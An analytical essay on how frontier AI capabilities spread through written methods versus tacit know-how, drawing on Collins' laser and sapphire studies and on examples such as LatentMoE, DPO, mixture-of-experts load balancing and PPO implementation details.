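# Codified Methods and Tacit Know-How in the Spread of Frontier AI Capabilities

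## Written methods, unwritten know-how and how a frontier model is made

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what current systems can do. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models, and other developers follow some time later with models of similar ability. This spread of a capability, or of the means to build it, from its first developer to others is usually called diffusion. Its speed depends partly on money and chips and partly on knowledge. Some of that knowledge is codified, meaning that someone has written it down well enough for a competent stranger to use, in a paper, a code repository, a configuration file or a released model. Some is undisclosed, meaning that the developer could write it down, and often has, but keeps it from outsiders. Some is tacit know-how, which people use without having written it down,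 or without being able to write all of it down, and which others learn mainly through practice and contact. The proportions matter to anyone who wants to forecast or slow diffusion, because undisclosed knowledge can leak in a day, while tacit know-how takes about as long to pass on as it takes to learn.

### Tacit, or just not written down?

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher, who argued that we can know more than we can tell. Kimble, in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*, recounts Polanyi's example of a carpenter driving a nail. The carpenter attends to the nail and is only dimly aware of the hammer, but that awareness guides his hand. Polanyi also held that every formula, map or written instruction needs a reader's tacit skill before it means anything, so no amount of writing could replace skill altogether.

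Economists found this hard to work with. *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (Cowan, David and Foray, 2000) is a sceptic's guide to the subject. In Kimble's account, their complaint was that writers had come to use "tacit" for anything uncodified. Cowan and his co-authors set aside knowledge that nobody could articulate as not very interesting, and turned to knowledge that people could articulate but have not. They argued that whether people codify such knowledge depends on the perceived costs and benefits. The largest cost is often that of the codebook, their term for the shared vocabulary and standards a reader needs to decode a document. Where no codebook exists, somebody has to work out the concepts and the language first, which is expensive, and more so while practitioners still disagree.

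They also described groups that write their knowledge down, learn it thoroughly, and stop consulting the text. A visitor who sees such a group working without instructions can easily conclude, wrongly, that no instructions could exist. Cowan and his co-authors thought that many studies of tacit knowledge had made this mistake.

If the economists are right, tacit knowledge shrinks whenever writing things down becomes cheaper or more rewarding, and *The Economics of Codification and the Diffusion of Knowledge* (Cowan and Foray, 1997) had already argued that technical change was generally making it cheaper. If Polanyi is right, some knowledge will stay tacit however much is spent on writing it down. *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?* (Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall, 2002) took a position nearer to Polanyi's. It objected that the economists had blurred the difference between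 knowing facts about the world and having a skill, and that people can rarely write down a whole body of knowledge without losing part of it.

Machine learning seems to support the economists in one respect, since a training run consists of code and configuration files, and much of the method is therefore written down in the course of the work. But the code doesn't necessarily record the reasons for the choices in it. Georgescu and Narayanamurti, in *Can AI Make Scientific Breakthroughs?*, point out that scientific articles almost never document dead ends, and that some supposedly tacit knowledge is just information nobody bothered to record, such as the rationale for a design choice. They see no intrinsic barrier to recording it, but little incentive to do so, since know-how gives its holders a competitive advantage.

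### The TEA laser

The best-known evidence that written instructions can fall short comes from *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), which followed the spread of the transversely excited atmospheric-pressure carbon dioxide (TEA) laser from the Canadian defence laboratory that invented it. Gas lasers need a uniform electrical discharge through the gas, and at high pressure the discharge tends to collapse into an arc. The laboratory prevented this by using pulses too short for an arc to form, sent across the line of the beam instead of along it. It announced the device early in 1970, after two years of secrecy. The equipment needed to copy the laser was inexpensive, at perhaps £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

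In the summer of 1971 Collins located seven British laboratories that had built TEA lasers or were trying to. He interviewed people at each, and later at the five North American laboratories through which the technique had reached Britain. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. Apart from the inventors, the laboratories with working lasers had learned by visiting or telephoning a laboratory that already had one, or by exchanging staff with it. Collins mapped twelve such transfers, and in four of them somebody moved for a longer stay.

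Part of the trouble was that scientists were reluctant to share what they knew. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article contains "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Laboratories rarely turned visitors away, but some hosts told them only what they asked about. This hid information effectively because a visitor who has not built the device does not know what to ask.

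Reticence does not explain everything, though, because the people with working lasers did not know which details mattered. One laboratory's success turned out to depend on the inductance of a transformer, which everyone at the time thought insignificant. Collins gave a similar example in his *Q&A* with Physics Today. A builder working from a circuit diagram would naturally stand the heavy capacitor on the bench, but the lead to the top electrode would then be too long and its inductance too high for the laser to work. A builder who had visited a working laboratory would have put up an awkward metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

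Written detail could also make the work seem harder than it was. For one version of the laser, the source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One laboratory found the machining impossible. Another British group filed the shapes roughly from templates, and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked. Collins reckoned that collaboration could have saved about six months and £2,000 here.

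Two people described trying to learn to build a laser from a middleman who had all the details but had never built one. Both attempts failed. This is perhaps the most telling evidence in the study, since such a middleman can offer roughly what a written document can.

The sample is small, and Collins found his laboratories by asking each one for the names of others, a method that could miss anyone working only from the journals. He checked by sending a questionnaire to every British physics department and searching grant applications and citations, and found no such isolated groups. He also conceded that a new, experimental field was probably unusually well suited to his thesis, and he did not claim that building a laser from the literature was impossible. The literature was also improving. One later article gave scale drawings, machining instructions and manufacturers' part numbers, but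 an American university group that set out to follow it began by telephoning its authors to ask whether the tolerances were correct. Meanwhile, Canadian firms had started to sell finished lasers, and one British laboratory bought one after failing to build its own.

### Kinds of tacit knowledge

Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, later sorted the knowledge that passes between scientists through personal contact into five kinds. Concealed knowledge is what a scientist prefers not to tell, or what a journal has no room to print. Collins found it philosophically dull, and in the vocabulary used above it is undisclosed, not tacit. Mismatched salience occurs when an experiment has so many variables that two groups attend to different ones, so the expert does not think to mention something and the learner does not think to ask. Ostensive knowledge requires someone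 to point at the thing, because words, diagrams and photographs cannot convey it. Unrecognised knowledge consists of things an expert does without realising that they matter, which a visitor picks up without either of them noticing. Uncognizable knowledge covers abilities like forming acceptable sentences in one's own language, which people acquire by immersion and cannot explain.

His test case was the measurement of quality factors in sapphire crystals. A crystal with a high quality factor vibrates for a very long time once set in motion. A group at Moscow State University had claimed for about twenty years that sapphire had quality factors of up to 4×10⁸ at room temperature, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had measured more than about 5×10⁷. Physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Moscow physicist then spent a week in Glasgow, but they still didn't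 get a high reading. The Moscow physicist returned to Glasgow in 1999, and after another week's work the joint group measured more than 10⁸. A member of the Glasgow team soon repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

The Glasgow group learned largely patience from their visitor. They had usually accepted a value once several runs agreed, whereas he would go on for days, varying the settings by tiny amounts. He also pumped the vacuum chamber for half as long, accepting a worse vacuum in exploratory runs so that he could fit in more of them, and he hung the crystal from a much shorter thread. A published diagram showed the short thread, but a reader could easily take the diagram for a schematic. Collins classed the vacuum and the thread length as concealed knowledge, mismatched salience or some mixture of the two. According to a Nature editorial, the thread also needed grease,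 and the Western researchers struggled for years with various lubricants before they realised that one of the Russians sometimes ran the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear.

Almost everything in this list can be stated in a sentence once somebody knows that it matters, which supports the economists' view. But nobody could write those sentences until the two groups had worked side by side. In a later book, Collins gave more weight to what he called collective tacit knowledge, which belongs to a community more than to any of its members. Taber (2013), reviewing the book, treats the craft knowledge that limits transfer between laboratories as an example. If that is right, hiring one good person away from a successful team may not transfer all of the team's abilities.

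### What the recipient has to bring

Whether a document counts as codified depends on the reader. Cohen and Levinthal's *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) uses the term for a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. It argues that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows, from basic skills and a shared language to recent developments in the field. Similarly, in the laser study, the number of visits a laboratory needed depended partly on the expertise it already had, though luck also played a part. A training report that one company can follow could therefore be nearly useless to another with less expertise.

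Teece (1977), in *Technology transfer by multinational firms*, measured the difficulty of transfer in money. He studied manufacturing technologies that firms moved from plants in one country to plants in another, and defined the cost of transfer as the value of the resources needed to make the move succeed. The measure is useful because the sender generally wants the recipient to succeed, so the cost mostly reflects teaching, learning and getting the process to run in a new place, rather than secrecy. If blueprints were sufficient by themselves, transfer would cost little more than mailing them.

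### Three reasons why an outsider fails

An outsider who fails to match a frontier model may lack tacit know-how, may lack information that the developer is withholding, or may know what to do but be unable to pay for the computing. These failures look alike from a distance, though in principle an experiment could tell them apart. If the outsider succeeds after receiving every internal document, the obstacle was withheld information. If the documents do not help but a larger cluster does, the obstacle was compute. If the outsider has both and still fails, the obstacle is tacit know-how. Nobody can run this experiment cleanly on a frontier developer, so the evidence usually comes from cases in which one of the obstacles happens to be absent.

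These obstacles are also overcome in different ways. Undisclosed knowledge can spread all at once, through a publication, a leak, a former employee or an inspection of the released product, and an outsider can sometimes rediscover it. A compute barrier falls as chips get cheaper, methods get more efficient or someone raises more money. Collins lists four ways to overcome the barrier of tacit knowledge: people in contact show each other what was not obvious; scientists work out why a habit worked; people pick up through contact a skill that nobody yet understands; or someone builds the procedure into a turnkey device, so the user no longer needs the skill. The laser that the British laboratory bought is an example of the fourth. So is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, although having the model does not teach someone how to make the next one.

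In practice, the three can substitute for each other. If a paper omits five settings, each with four plausible values, there are 4⁵, or 1,024, possible combinations. A developer with plenty of compute can test these on small models, and one with experienced staff can guess most of the settings. A developer with neither is stuck, even though it is missing only five values.

A developer that demonstrates a new capability also reveals that it is possible. A physicist told Collins that the helium-neon laser took so much patience to start that nobody would believe it could work without having been told. "Once you know it will go you can do it", he said. Similarly, a rival who has seen a new capability demonstrated knows at least that it is worth continuing to look for a way to achieve it.

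### How a frontier model is made

Engineers first collect text from web pages, books, code repositories and licensed archives. They strip out menus and markup, remove duplicates, and filter out text they judge to be low-quality. They then choose the data mixture, which is the proportion of text to sample from each source. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and converts each token into a number that the model can process.

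The model itself is a very large mathematical function. Its adjustable numbers are its parameters, and people use "weights" for nearly the same thing, especially for the file of trained values. In pretraining, the longest stage for most of the history of these models, the function receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss measures how poorly it did:

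$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token that actually came next and $T$ is the number of tokens. If the model had given the right token a probability of one half, that token adds about 0.69 to the sum; at one tenth it adds about 2.30. The training software works out in which direction to nudge each parameter $\theta$ to lower the loss, and takes a small step, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L$. It does this over and over, on fresh text each time. (Real systems use a more elaborate version of the step.)

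The step size $\eta$, or learning rate, is a hyperparameter, a setting that people choose before training rather than one the model learns from data. Other hyperparameters include the number of layers and the batch size, which is how much text goes into each step. These choices, together with the data, the architecture and the order of the stages, make up the training recipe. Developers cannot afford to try many recipes at full size, so they test changes on a scaling ladder, a series of models of growing size trained in the same way, and bet that changes that help the smaller models will also help at full size.

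Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter per token, with two used to compute the prediction and about four to work out the corrections. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020 and small by present standards, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. A chip rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and running at 40 per cent of that rate would take about 25 years to do this, and a thousand such chips would take about nine days. That percentage is called the model FLOP utilisation, and raising it takes a distinct set of skills.

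Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design to save arithmetic. Parts of the network consist of many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router sends each token to only a few of them. If a layer has 64 experts and uses 4 per token, the model has to store all 64 but does the arithmetic for only 4 for each token. The design also requires the developer to keep the router from sending too many tokens to some experts and too few to others.

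After most of pretraining, many developers add a stage called mid-training. The model is usually still trained to predict the next token, but the data shift towards smaller, better sources, such as mathematics, code and long documents. Developers often also lower the learning rate and increase the length of text the model can handle. They differ on where the stage begins and ends.

The pretrained model can continue a text but is an unreliable assistant, so developers train it further, in a stage called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of good answers. In preference tuning, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them (for code, the grader can run tests), and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more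 likely. Post-training can also include distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer can use distillation to pass a large model's abilities to a cheaper one. An outsider with access to the large model's answers can do the same without learning how the large model was made.

Serving means running the finished model for users. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-3's weights take up 350 gigabytes, so they need at least five chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, not counting working space. The serving software splits the model across chips, groups requests from many users to keep the chips busy, and stores intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them for each new one. Reinforcement learning uses the same software to generate the model's attempts before they are graded, so slow serving also slows training.

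## Architectures and training objectives

The architecture and the training objective are the easiest ingredients of a frontier model to copy. The architecture specifies what kinds of layers the model has, how large they are and how they connect. The training objective is the quantity that training raises or lowers, such as the next-token loss. Both usually fit into a few equations, so a paper can describe them fully enough for a stranger to write the code. Developers can also test them with little compute on a scaling ladder. Releasing a model's weights also reveals its architecture, because nobody can run the weights without knowing how the layers fit together. A release reveals less about the objective, since running a model doesn't require the loss function that trained it, so objectives spread mostly through papers.

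### What Microsoft AI borrowed

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report from June 2026, shows how much a developer can take from such papers. It describes a reasoning model (one that works through a problem in text before answering) with about 1 trillion parameters, of which 35 billion are active for any one token. Microsoft AI trained the model without distillation from third-party models, though its staff may have drawn on what they learned in earlier jobs.

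Microsoft AI's model is a Transformer, like nearly all current language models. It alternates attention layers, where each token draws on information from earlier tokens, with feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Its attention design follows Gemma 3, an open-weight model family that Google released in 2025. To save computation and memory, five of every six attention layers use only a short window of recent text (512 tokens in Microsoft AI's version), while the sixth uses all the preceding text.

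Half of the feed-forward layers use LatentMoE, a variant of mixture-of-experts that NVIDIA (2025) described in about a page of its Nemotron 3 white paper. In an ordinary mixture-of-experts layer, each token is a list of $d$ numbers, which the system must send to the chips that hold the chosen experts. On a large cluster, this traffic can become the bottleneck. LatentMoE first multiplies the list by a matrix that shrinks it to $\ell$ numbers. The experts work on the shorter list, and a second matrix expands the result back to $d$ numbers. This cuts traffic by a factor of $d/\ell$, and NVIDIA used the saving to add more experts.

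To test the idea, NVIDIA trained two models of about 73 billion parameters, with 8 billion active, on 1 trillion tokens each. The standard model had $d = 4096$ and used 6 of 128 experts per token. The second model shrank each token to $\ell = 1024$ and used 22 of 512. The second model did better on all five groups of benchmarks that NVIDIA reported, scoring 52.9 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, compared with 48.3 per cent for the standard model. By the six-FLOP rule, each run used about 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, less than a hundredth of the compute used in Microsoft AI's main pretraining run.

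NVIDIA published the white paper in December 2025 and a separate paper, *LatentMoE* (2026), in January. By March, according to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), users of NVIDIA's open training software could turn the design on by setting one option. Microsoft AI used the design in the last two of the five architecture generations that led to its model, so it must have adopted it before June.

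The other two borrowings, a tokenizer and a reinforcement learning objective, needed even less explanation. Microsoft AI used a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, that OpenAI had made public. It had seen some improvement from its own tokenizers, but chose OpenAI's because its in-house tools already worked with it. For reinforcement learning, it started from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an objective from the Chinese developer DeepSeek that scores each attempt against other attempts at the same problem. It made two changes to GRPO to keep training stable.

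| Borrowed part | Source | Published | Time to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local and global attention | Google (Gemma 3) | 2025 | under 18 months |
| LatentMoE | NVIDIA | December 2025 | 6 months |
| Tokenizer (o200k_base) | OpenAI | 2024 | about 2 years |
| GRPO | DeepSeek | 2024 | about 2 years |

These intervals partly reflect when Microsoft AI needed each technique. MAI-Thinking-1 was its first in-house reasoning model, so the two-year interval for GRPO is probably a poor measure of how hard GRPO is to copy. The interval for LatentMoE is a better measure, because Microsoft AI had its own mixture-of-experts designs to add it to. The list is also biased toward ideas that worked, since it omits any published ideas that Microsoft AI tried and dropped.

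### An objective that spread within months

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) shows how quickly a training objective can spread when it makes the work easier. Before DPO, preference tuning usually used reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers trained a separate reward model to predict which answers people preferred, then used its scores to train the language model with reinforcement learning, adding a penalty if the language model drifted too far from its starting point. This required training several models and generating new text throughout.

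Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. They began with a known result. For a given prompt and any reward function $r$, the best possible model under the drift penalty gives each answer $y$ the probability

$$p^*(y) = \frac{p_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $p_0(y)$ is the probability under the starting model and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one, and is very expensive to compute. But the equation can be solved for the reward, which then depends on the model's own probabilities plus a term in $Z$. The standard model of human preferences uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so the awkward term cancels. That leaves a loss that a developer can compute directly:

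$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log R_w - \log R_l)\big)\big], \qquad R_w = \frac{p(y_w)}{p_0(y_w)}, \quad R_l = \frac{p(y_l)}{p_0(y_l)}$$

Here $y_w$ is the answer people preferred, $y_l$ is the one they rejected, and $p$ is the probability of an answer under the model in training. The fraction $R_w$ is the preferred answer's current probability divided by its probability at the start of training, and $R_l$ is the same fraction for the rejected answer. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the dataset. At the start both fractions equal 1, so the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls to about 0.63.

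The direct preference optimization (DPO) loss pushes hardest on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. A reader might not have thought to add this weighting, but when Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler version without it, the model could degenerate. Anyone who copies the formula gets this safeguard, whether or not they understand its purpose.

DPO was easy to adopt because it needs only a set of compared answers, some of which were already public, and the probabilities that two copies of the model assign to them. Rafailov and colleagues also barely tuned it. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to human-written summaries about 61 per cent of the time, against 57 per cent for the usual reinforcement learning algorithm. Human raters comparing the two methods chose DPO's summaries 58 per cent of the time. The margins were modest, and the tests used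 models of at most 6 billion parameters, leaving larger ones to future work.

Other developers adopted direct preference optimization (DPO) within a year of the paper's release in May 2023. Hugging Face used it for Zephyr-7B in October, Mistral AI for the instruction-following version of Mixtral 8x7B in December, and Meta as part of the post-training of Llama 3 in April 2024. By March 2025 there was enough follow-up research to warrant a review, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025). These adoption dates all come from developers who published their methods, so they aren't evidence of how soon closed developers adopted DPO, if they did.

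### Disclosure stops, but the designs keep spreading

What OpenAI disclosed about its models changed sharply between 2020 and 2023. Its GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), listed the number of layers, their width, the batch size and the learning rate for eight models. The largest had 96 layers, each 12,288 numbers wide. The paper also named the five training datasets and gave each one's share of the mixture. OpenAI did not release the weights, but a reader with enough computing power could attempt a fairly close copy.

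OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) confirmed that GPT-4 was a Transformer trained to predict the next token on public and licensed data, then tuned with human feedback. It omitted the model's size and other details of its architecture, as well as the hardware, the amount of compute, how the dataset was built and the training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" and said it planned to share more with selected third parties. This knowledge was still as easy to codify as before, but OpenAI no longer disclosed it.

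Mixture-of-experts designs became common. The idea dates from the early 1990s, and researchers published a version for large neural networks in 2017. Mistral AI released the weights of Mixtral 8x7B in December 2023. A little over a year later, *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cited a larger Mixtral with 141 billion parameters, MiniMax-01 with 456 billion and DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion. Refinements spread too. In 2024 DeepSeek researchers proposed using many small experts plus a few shared ones that process every token. Qiu and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company Alibaba, used this design in their test models, and NVIDIA used it in the model described in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). That model has 2 shared experts and 128 small ones, of which it uses 6 per token.

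Nobody knows how much faster these methods would have spread if OpenAI had published GPT-4's design. Keeping an architecture secret only works if other developers who know something similar also keep quiet, and several had reasons to publish. Microsoft AI published the layer counts and widths of its whole model family, but in the same report it declined to list its datasets and data providers, partly for competitive reasons. It apparently considers its architecture less important to keep secret than its data.

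There is some evidence that two developers can use the same general kind of architecture and get noticeably different models. Microsoft AI compared an earlier model of its own, with 23 billion active parameters, against the base model of DeepSeek-V3.2, which has 37 billion. Both are mixture-of-experts models with more than 600 billion parameters in total. Microsoft's model predicted the text better on all four private tests. Microsoft AI chose the tests, and one of them consisted of its own training code, so the result may overstate its model's advantage.

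### Where a published design fails to transfer

It would be natural to conclude that architecture is fully codified. The best evidence against this is the problem of load balancing, which means keeping a mixture-of-experts router from overusing a few experts. The usual remedy adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\text{LBL} = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

where $N$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average probability that the router gives to that expert. The formula was public. But it doesn't specify which tokens to count, and Qiu and colleagues found that most open training software counted them separately within each micro-batch, the small slice of text that a group of chips processes at one time. A micro-batch may hold only a few documents.

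Suppose the router sends all code to one of two experts and all prose to the other. Over a batch that is half code and half prose, each expert gets half the tokens, and the penalty is at its minimum of 1. But if each micro-batch contains only code or only prose, one expert gets all its tokens and the penalty is 2, so software that calculated the penalty per micro-batch discouraged specialisation.

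Qiu and colleagues pooled the counts across the whole batch, which added less than 3 per cent to the running time under suitable settings. In a model with 15 billion parameters, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 48.1 to 54.3 per cent, although a Chinese-language exam score hardly changed. To test whether the gain came merely from counting more tokens, they computed the balance on a random sample of the whole batch that was no larger than a micro-batch. Nearly all of the improvement remained, so it came mainly from the variety of the text.

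This is much like the transformer in Collins's laser study, whose inductance everyone thought insignificant. The flaw was in open code that anyone could read, but few people had reason to look. Knowledge of it didn't stay tacit for long. After the paper came out, Microsoft AI adopted the pooled count and reported that pooling mattered much more than the choice of balancing method. With pooling, the penalty did about as well as the main alternative, from *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), which adjusts the router's scores instead of adding a penalty.

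Microsoft AI found that the best method for balancing load across experts could depend on expert capacity. Some systems cap the number of tokens an expert may accept at each step and drop the excess, which keeps memory use predictable. Even with a generous cap and few dropped tokens, experiments could lead to different conclusions from those without a cap. This is likely because better balance also reduces dropped tokens under a cap, giving strict balancing an advantage that disappears when the cap is removed. Microsoft AI removed the cap but gave no figures to support this finding. A paper can therefore be correct that one method beats another, yet the ranking may not hold in a reader's own system.

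LatentMoE also needed some interpretation. One of NVIDIA's captions says the shrunken tokens are for "expert routing and computation", which could suggest that the router works on them too. In the main text, however, the router works on the full-size tokens, and Microsoft AI's report stresses the same point. Adopting the design also took more than copying it. When Microsoft AI introduced LatentMoE, along with more experts and twice as many chips, its model FLOP utilisation fell from 22 to about 16 per cent, and its engineers had to rework the software to bring it back up to 20.

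DeepSeek, Alibaba and NVIDIA all used shared experts, but Microsoft AI found that they helped only in some layouts. It compared its own layout, which alternates mixture-of-experts layers with ordinary ones, with the more common practice of putting experts in every layer. On small models, adding a shared expert to the common layout made it slightly better than Microsoft's for a given amount of arithmetic. In Microsoft's layout, shared experts made little or no difference. When Microsoft AI measured training time instead of arithmetic, its own layout took about 82 per cent as long to reach the same loss. That figure depends on its chips and software, so a company with different ones could run the same comparison and reasonably choose the common layout.

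## Implementation details and hyperparameters that papers leave out

After choosing an architecture and a training objective, a developer still has many smaller choices to make, such as how large the initial weights should be and how far to lower the learning rate by the end of training. Papers often leave these out, though most could be reported in one number or one line of code. A wrong choice can ruin a run or cancel the benefit of the method a reader wanted to copy.

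### Older evidence from reinforcement learning

The best measurements of this problem date from 2017 to 2022 and come from reinforcement learning on simulated robots and Atari video games. The models were tiny by present standards, but newer training methods are based on the ones used then. GRPO, which Microsoft AI adapted for its reasoning model, is a variant of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which OpenAI researchers published in 2017.

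In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated cheetah to run, repeating the training ten times and changing only the random seed, the number that determines the initial weights and other chance events. They split the ten runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The averages differed so much (p = 0.0016) that a reader would have thought they came from two different algorithms. This single split shows that such a gap can occur, but not that it is common. But according to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer.

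They also compared three implementations of an older algorithm, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), with the same hyperparameters. On the cheetah task the implementations scored 1,939, 834 and 205. The one that scored 205 came first on another task, which used a hopping robot. Henderson and colleagues did not trace which code differences were responsible, as *How to Make Deep RL Work in Practice* (2020) points out.

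Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, did trace them for PPO. Both PPO and TRPO try to keep each update small, because experience gathered by the old model is a poor guide to improving a very different one. TRPO does this by solving an expensive constrained problem. PPO instead maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\right)\right]$$

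where $\rho$ is an action's current probability divided by its probability when the model took it, and $A$ is how much better than expected the action turned out. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the objective gives no further reward for making a good action more than 1.2 times as likely as before. Researchers generally credited this clipping for PPO's advantage over TRPO.

But OpenAI's PPO code also contained at least nine other changes that the paper barely described or did not mention, such as dividing rewards by a running measure of their spread. Engstrom and colleagues tried four of these in all 16 combinations. Three of them (the reward scaling, the scheme for setting initial weights and a falling learning rate) were necessary for the highest scores. They then trained both algorithms with and without the extra details, using at least 80 runs for each average:

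| Simulated robot | TRPO | TRPO with extra details | PPO without extra details | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2,791 | 3,050 | 2,735 | 3,292 |
| Hopper | 2,043 | 2,466 | 2,142 | 2,513 |
| Humanoid | 586 | 1,030 | 674 | 806 |

On Hopper, PPO beat TRPO by 470 points, and adding the details to TRPO closed 423 of them. On Humanoid, TRPO with the details beat PPO, while on Walker2d the details closed only about half the gap. The comparison slightly favours TRPO, because Engstrom and colleagues searched for the set of details that suited it best and added one of their own, whereas PPO had OpenAI's fixed set. Still, much of PPO's apparent advantage came from lines of code that few people had thought worth discussing. OpenAI had released those lines, so they are closer to what Collins called unrecognised knowledge than to something it was hiding.

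### What happens when a detail is missing

*The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) lists what a programmer has to match to reproduce OpenAI's results and links each item to the relevant line of code.

One item is to divide every pixel value by 255, which converts Atari images from a range of 0 to 255 to a range of 0 to 1. When the post's writers left this step out, they measured a drastic change in the model's behaviour after the first update. They thought the initial weights were the likely cause. If those weights suit inputs of at most 1, the same small adjustment to a weight can move the output up to 255 times as far when the inputs aren't scaled.

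Another detail concerns the last layer, which gives each possible action a score. OpenAI's code sets the initial weights of this layer at a very small scale, 0.01, compared with about 1.4 for the hidden layers. If an untrained model would otherwise score two actions at 3 and 0, it would choose the first about 95 per cent of the time, even though the scores are arbitrary, and would learn little about the second. Multiplying the scores by 0.01 reduces that to about 51 per cent, so the model starts by trying both.

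Programmers also often get the order of playing and training wrong. Playing a whole game before training on it can take a lot of memory, since a game of StarCraft II can last 100,000 steps. For Atari, PPO plays eight copies of the game for 128 steps each, trains on those 1,024 steps, and then resumes the games where they stopped. Since most of the games are unfinished, the program has to estimate the reward still to come. Without that estimate, it would treat every pause as the end of a game.

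Some omissions are harder to notice. PPO uses an optimiser called Adam, which divides each correction by its typical recent size plus a small constant that prevents division by zero. OpenAI's code sets the constant to 10⁻⁵, while the default in PyTorch, a popular programming library, is 10⁻⁸. When a parameter's typical correction is around 10⁻⁵, OpenAI's value makes the step about half as large as PyTorch's does. The PPO paper doesn't mention the constant, and OpenAI's code doesn't offer it as a setting. The post's writers included it to get an exact match and don't claim that it matters much.

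Other details probably don't matter at all. One of them, a second kind of clipping, may even hurt performance, according to a large study by Andrychowicz and colleagues that the post cites. Another line of code presses the fire button at the start of each game, because some games don't begin until the player presses it. According to the post's informal inquiries, nobody at DeepMind or OpenAI knew where this line came from.

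### Transformer changes that stop working elsewhere

Random seeds matter much less in pretraining. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) repeated a short pretraining run five times, and the loss was 2.182 with a standard deviation of only 0.005. But the improvements developers look for in pretraining are often small too, and many depend on the setup in which they are tested.

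Narang and colleagues, most of them at Google, reimplemented dozens of published changes to the Transformer in a single codebase. They used a baseline with 223 million parameters and kept the hyperparameters fixed. Most of the changes did not help. Those that did were mostly minor adjustments, changes that made the model larger or slower, or ideas first developed in that codebase.

To check for mistakes in their own implementations, the researchers wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques, and all six who replied confirmed that the new version was correct. They also tested whether different hyperparameters would help one method, the Universal Transformer, by trying 25 configurations. Only two improved on the first attempt. The best reduced the loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the ordinary Transformer's 2.182. They also argued that if tuning were the whole problem, a few methods should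 have worked well with the fixed settings by chance.

That last argument is weaker than it looks, because the settings came largely from T5, an earlier Google model very similar to the baseline, and so favored the baseline. The success of ideas from the same codebase is also hard to interpret, because some of their inventors co-wrote the study. They may have brought settings they had never written down, or their ideas may have suited that codebase from the start. In either case, a reader with only the original paper would have lacked something that helped the idea work.

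The small changes lasted better. Narang and colleagues found gains from SwiGLU, a different formula inside the feed-forward layers, and from RMS normalisation, a simpler way to keep the values passed between layers at a steady size. Microsoft AI used both in 2026.

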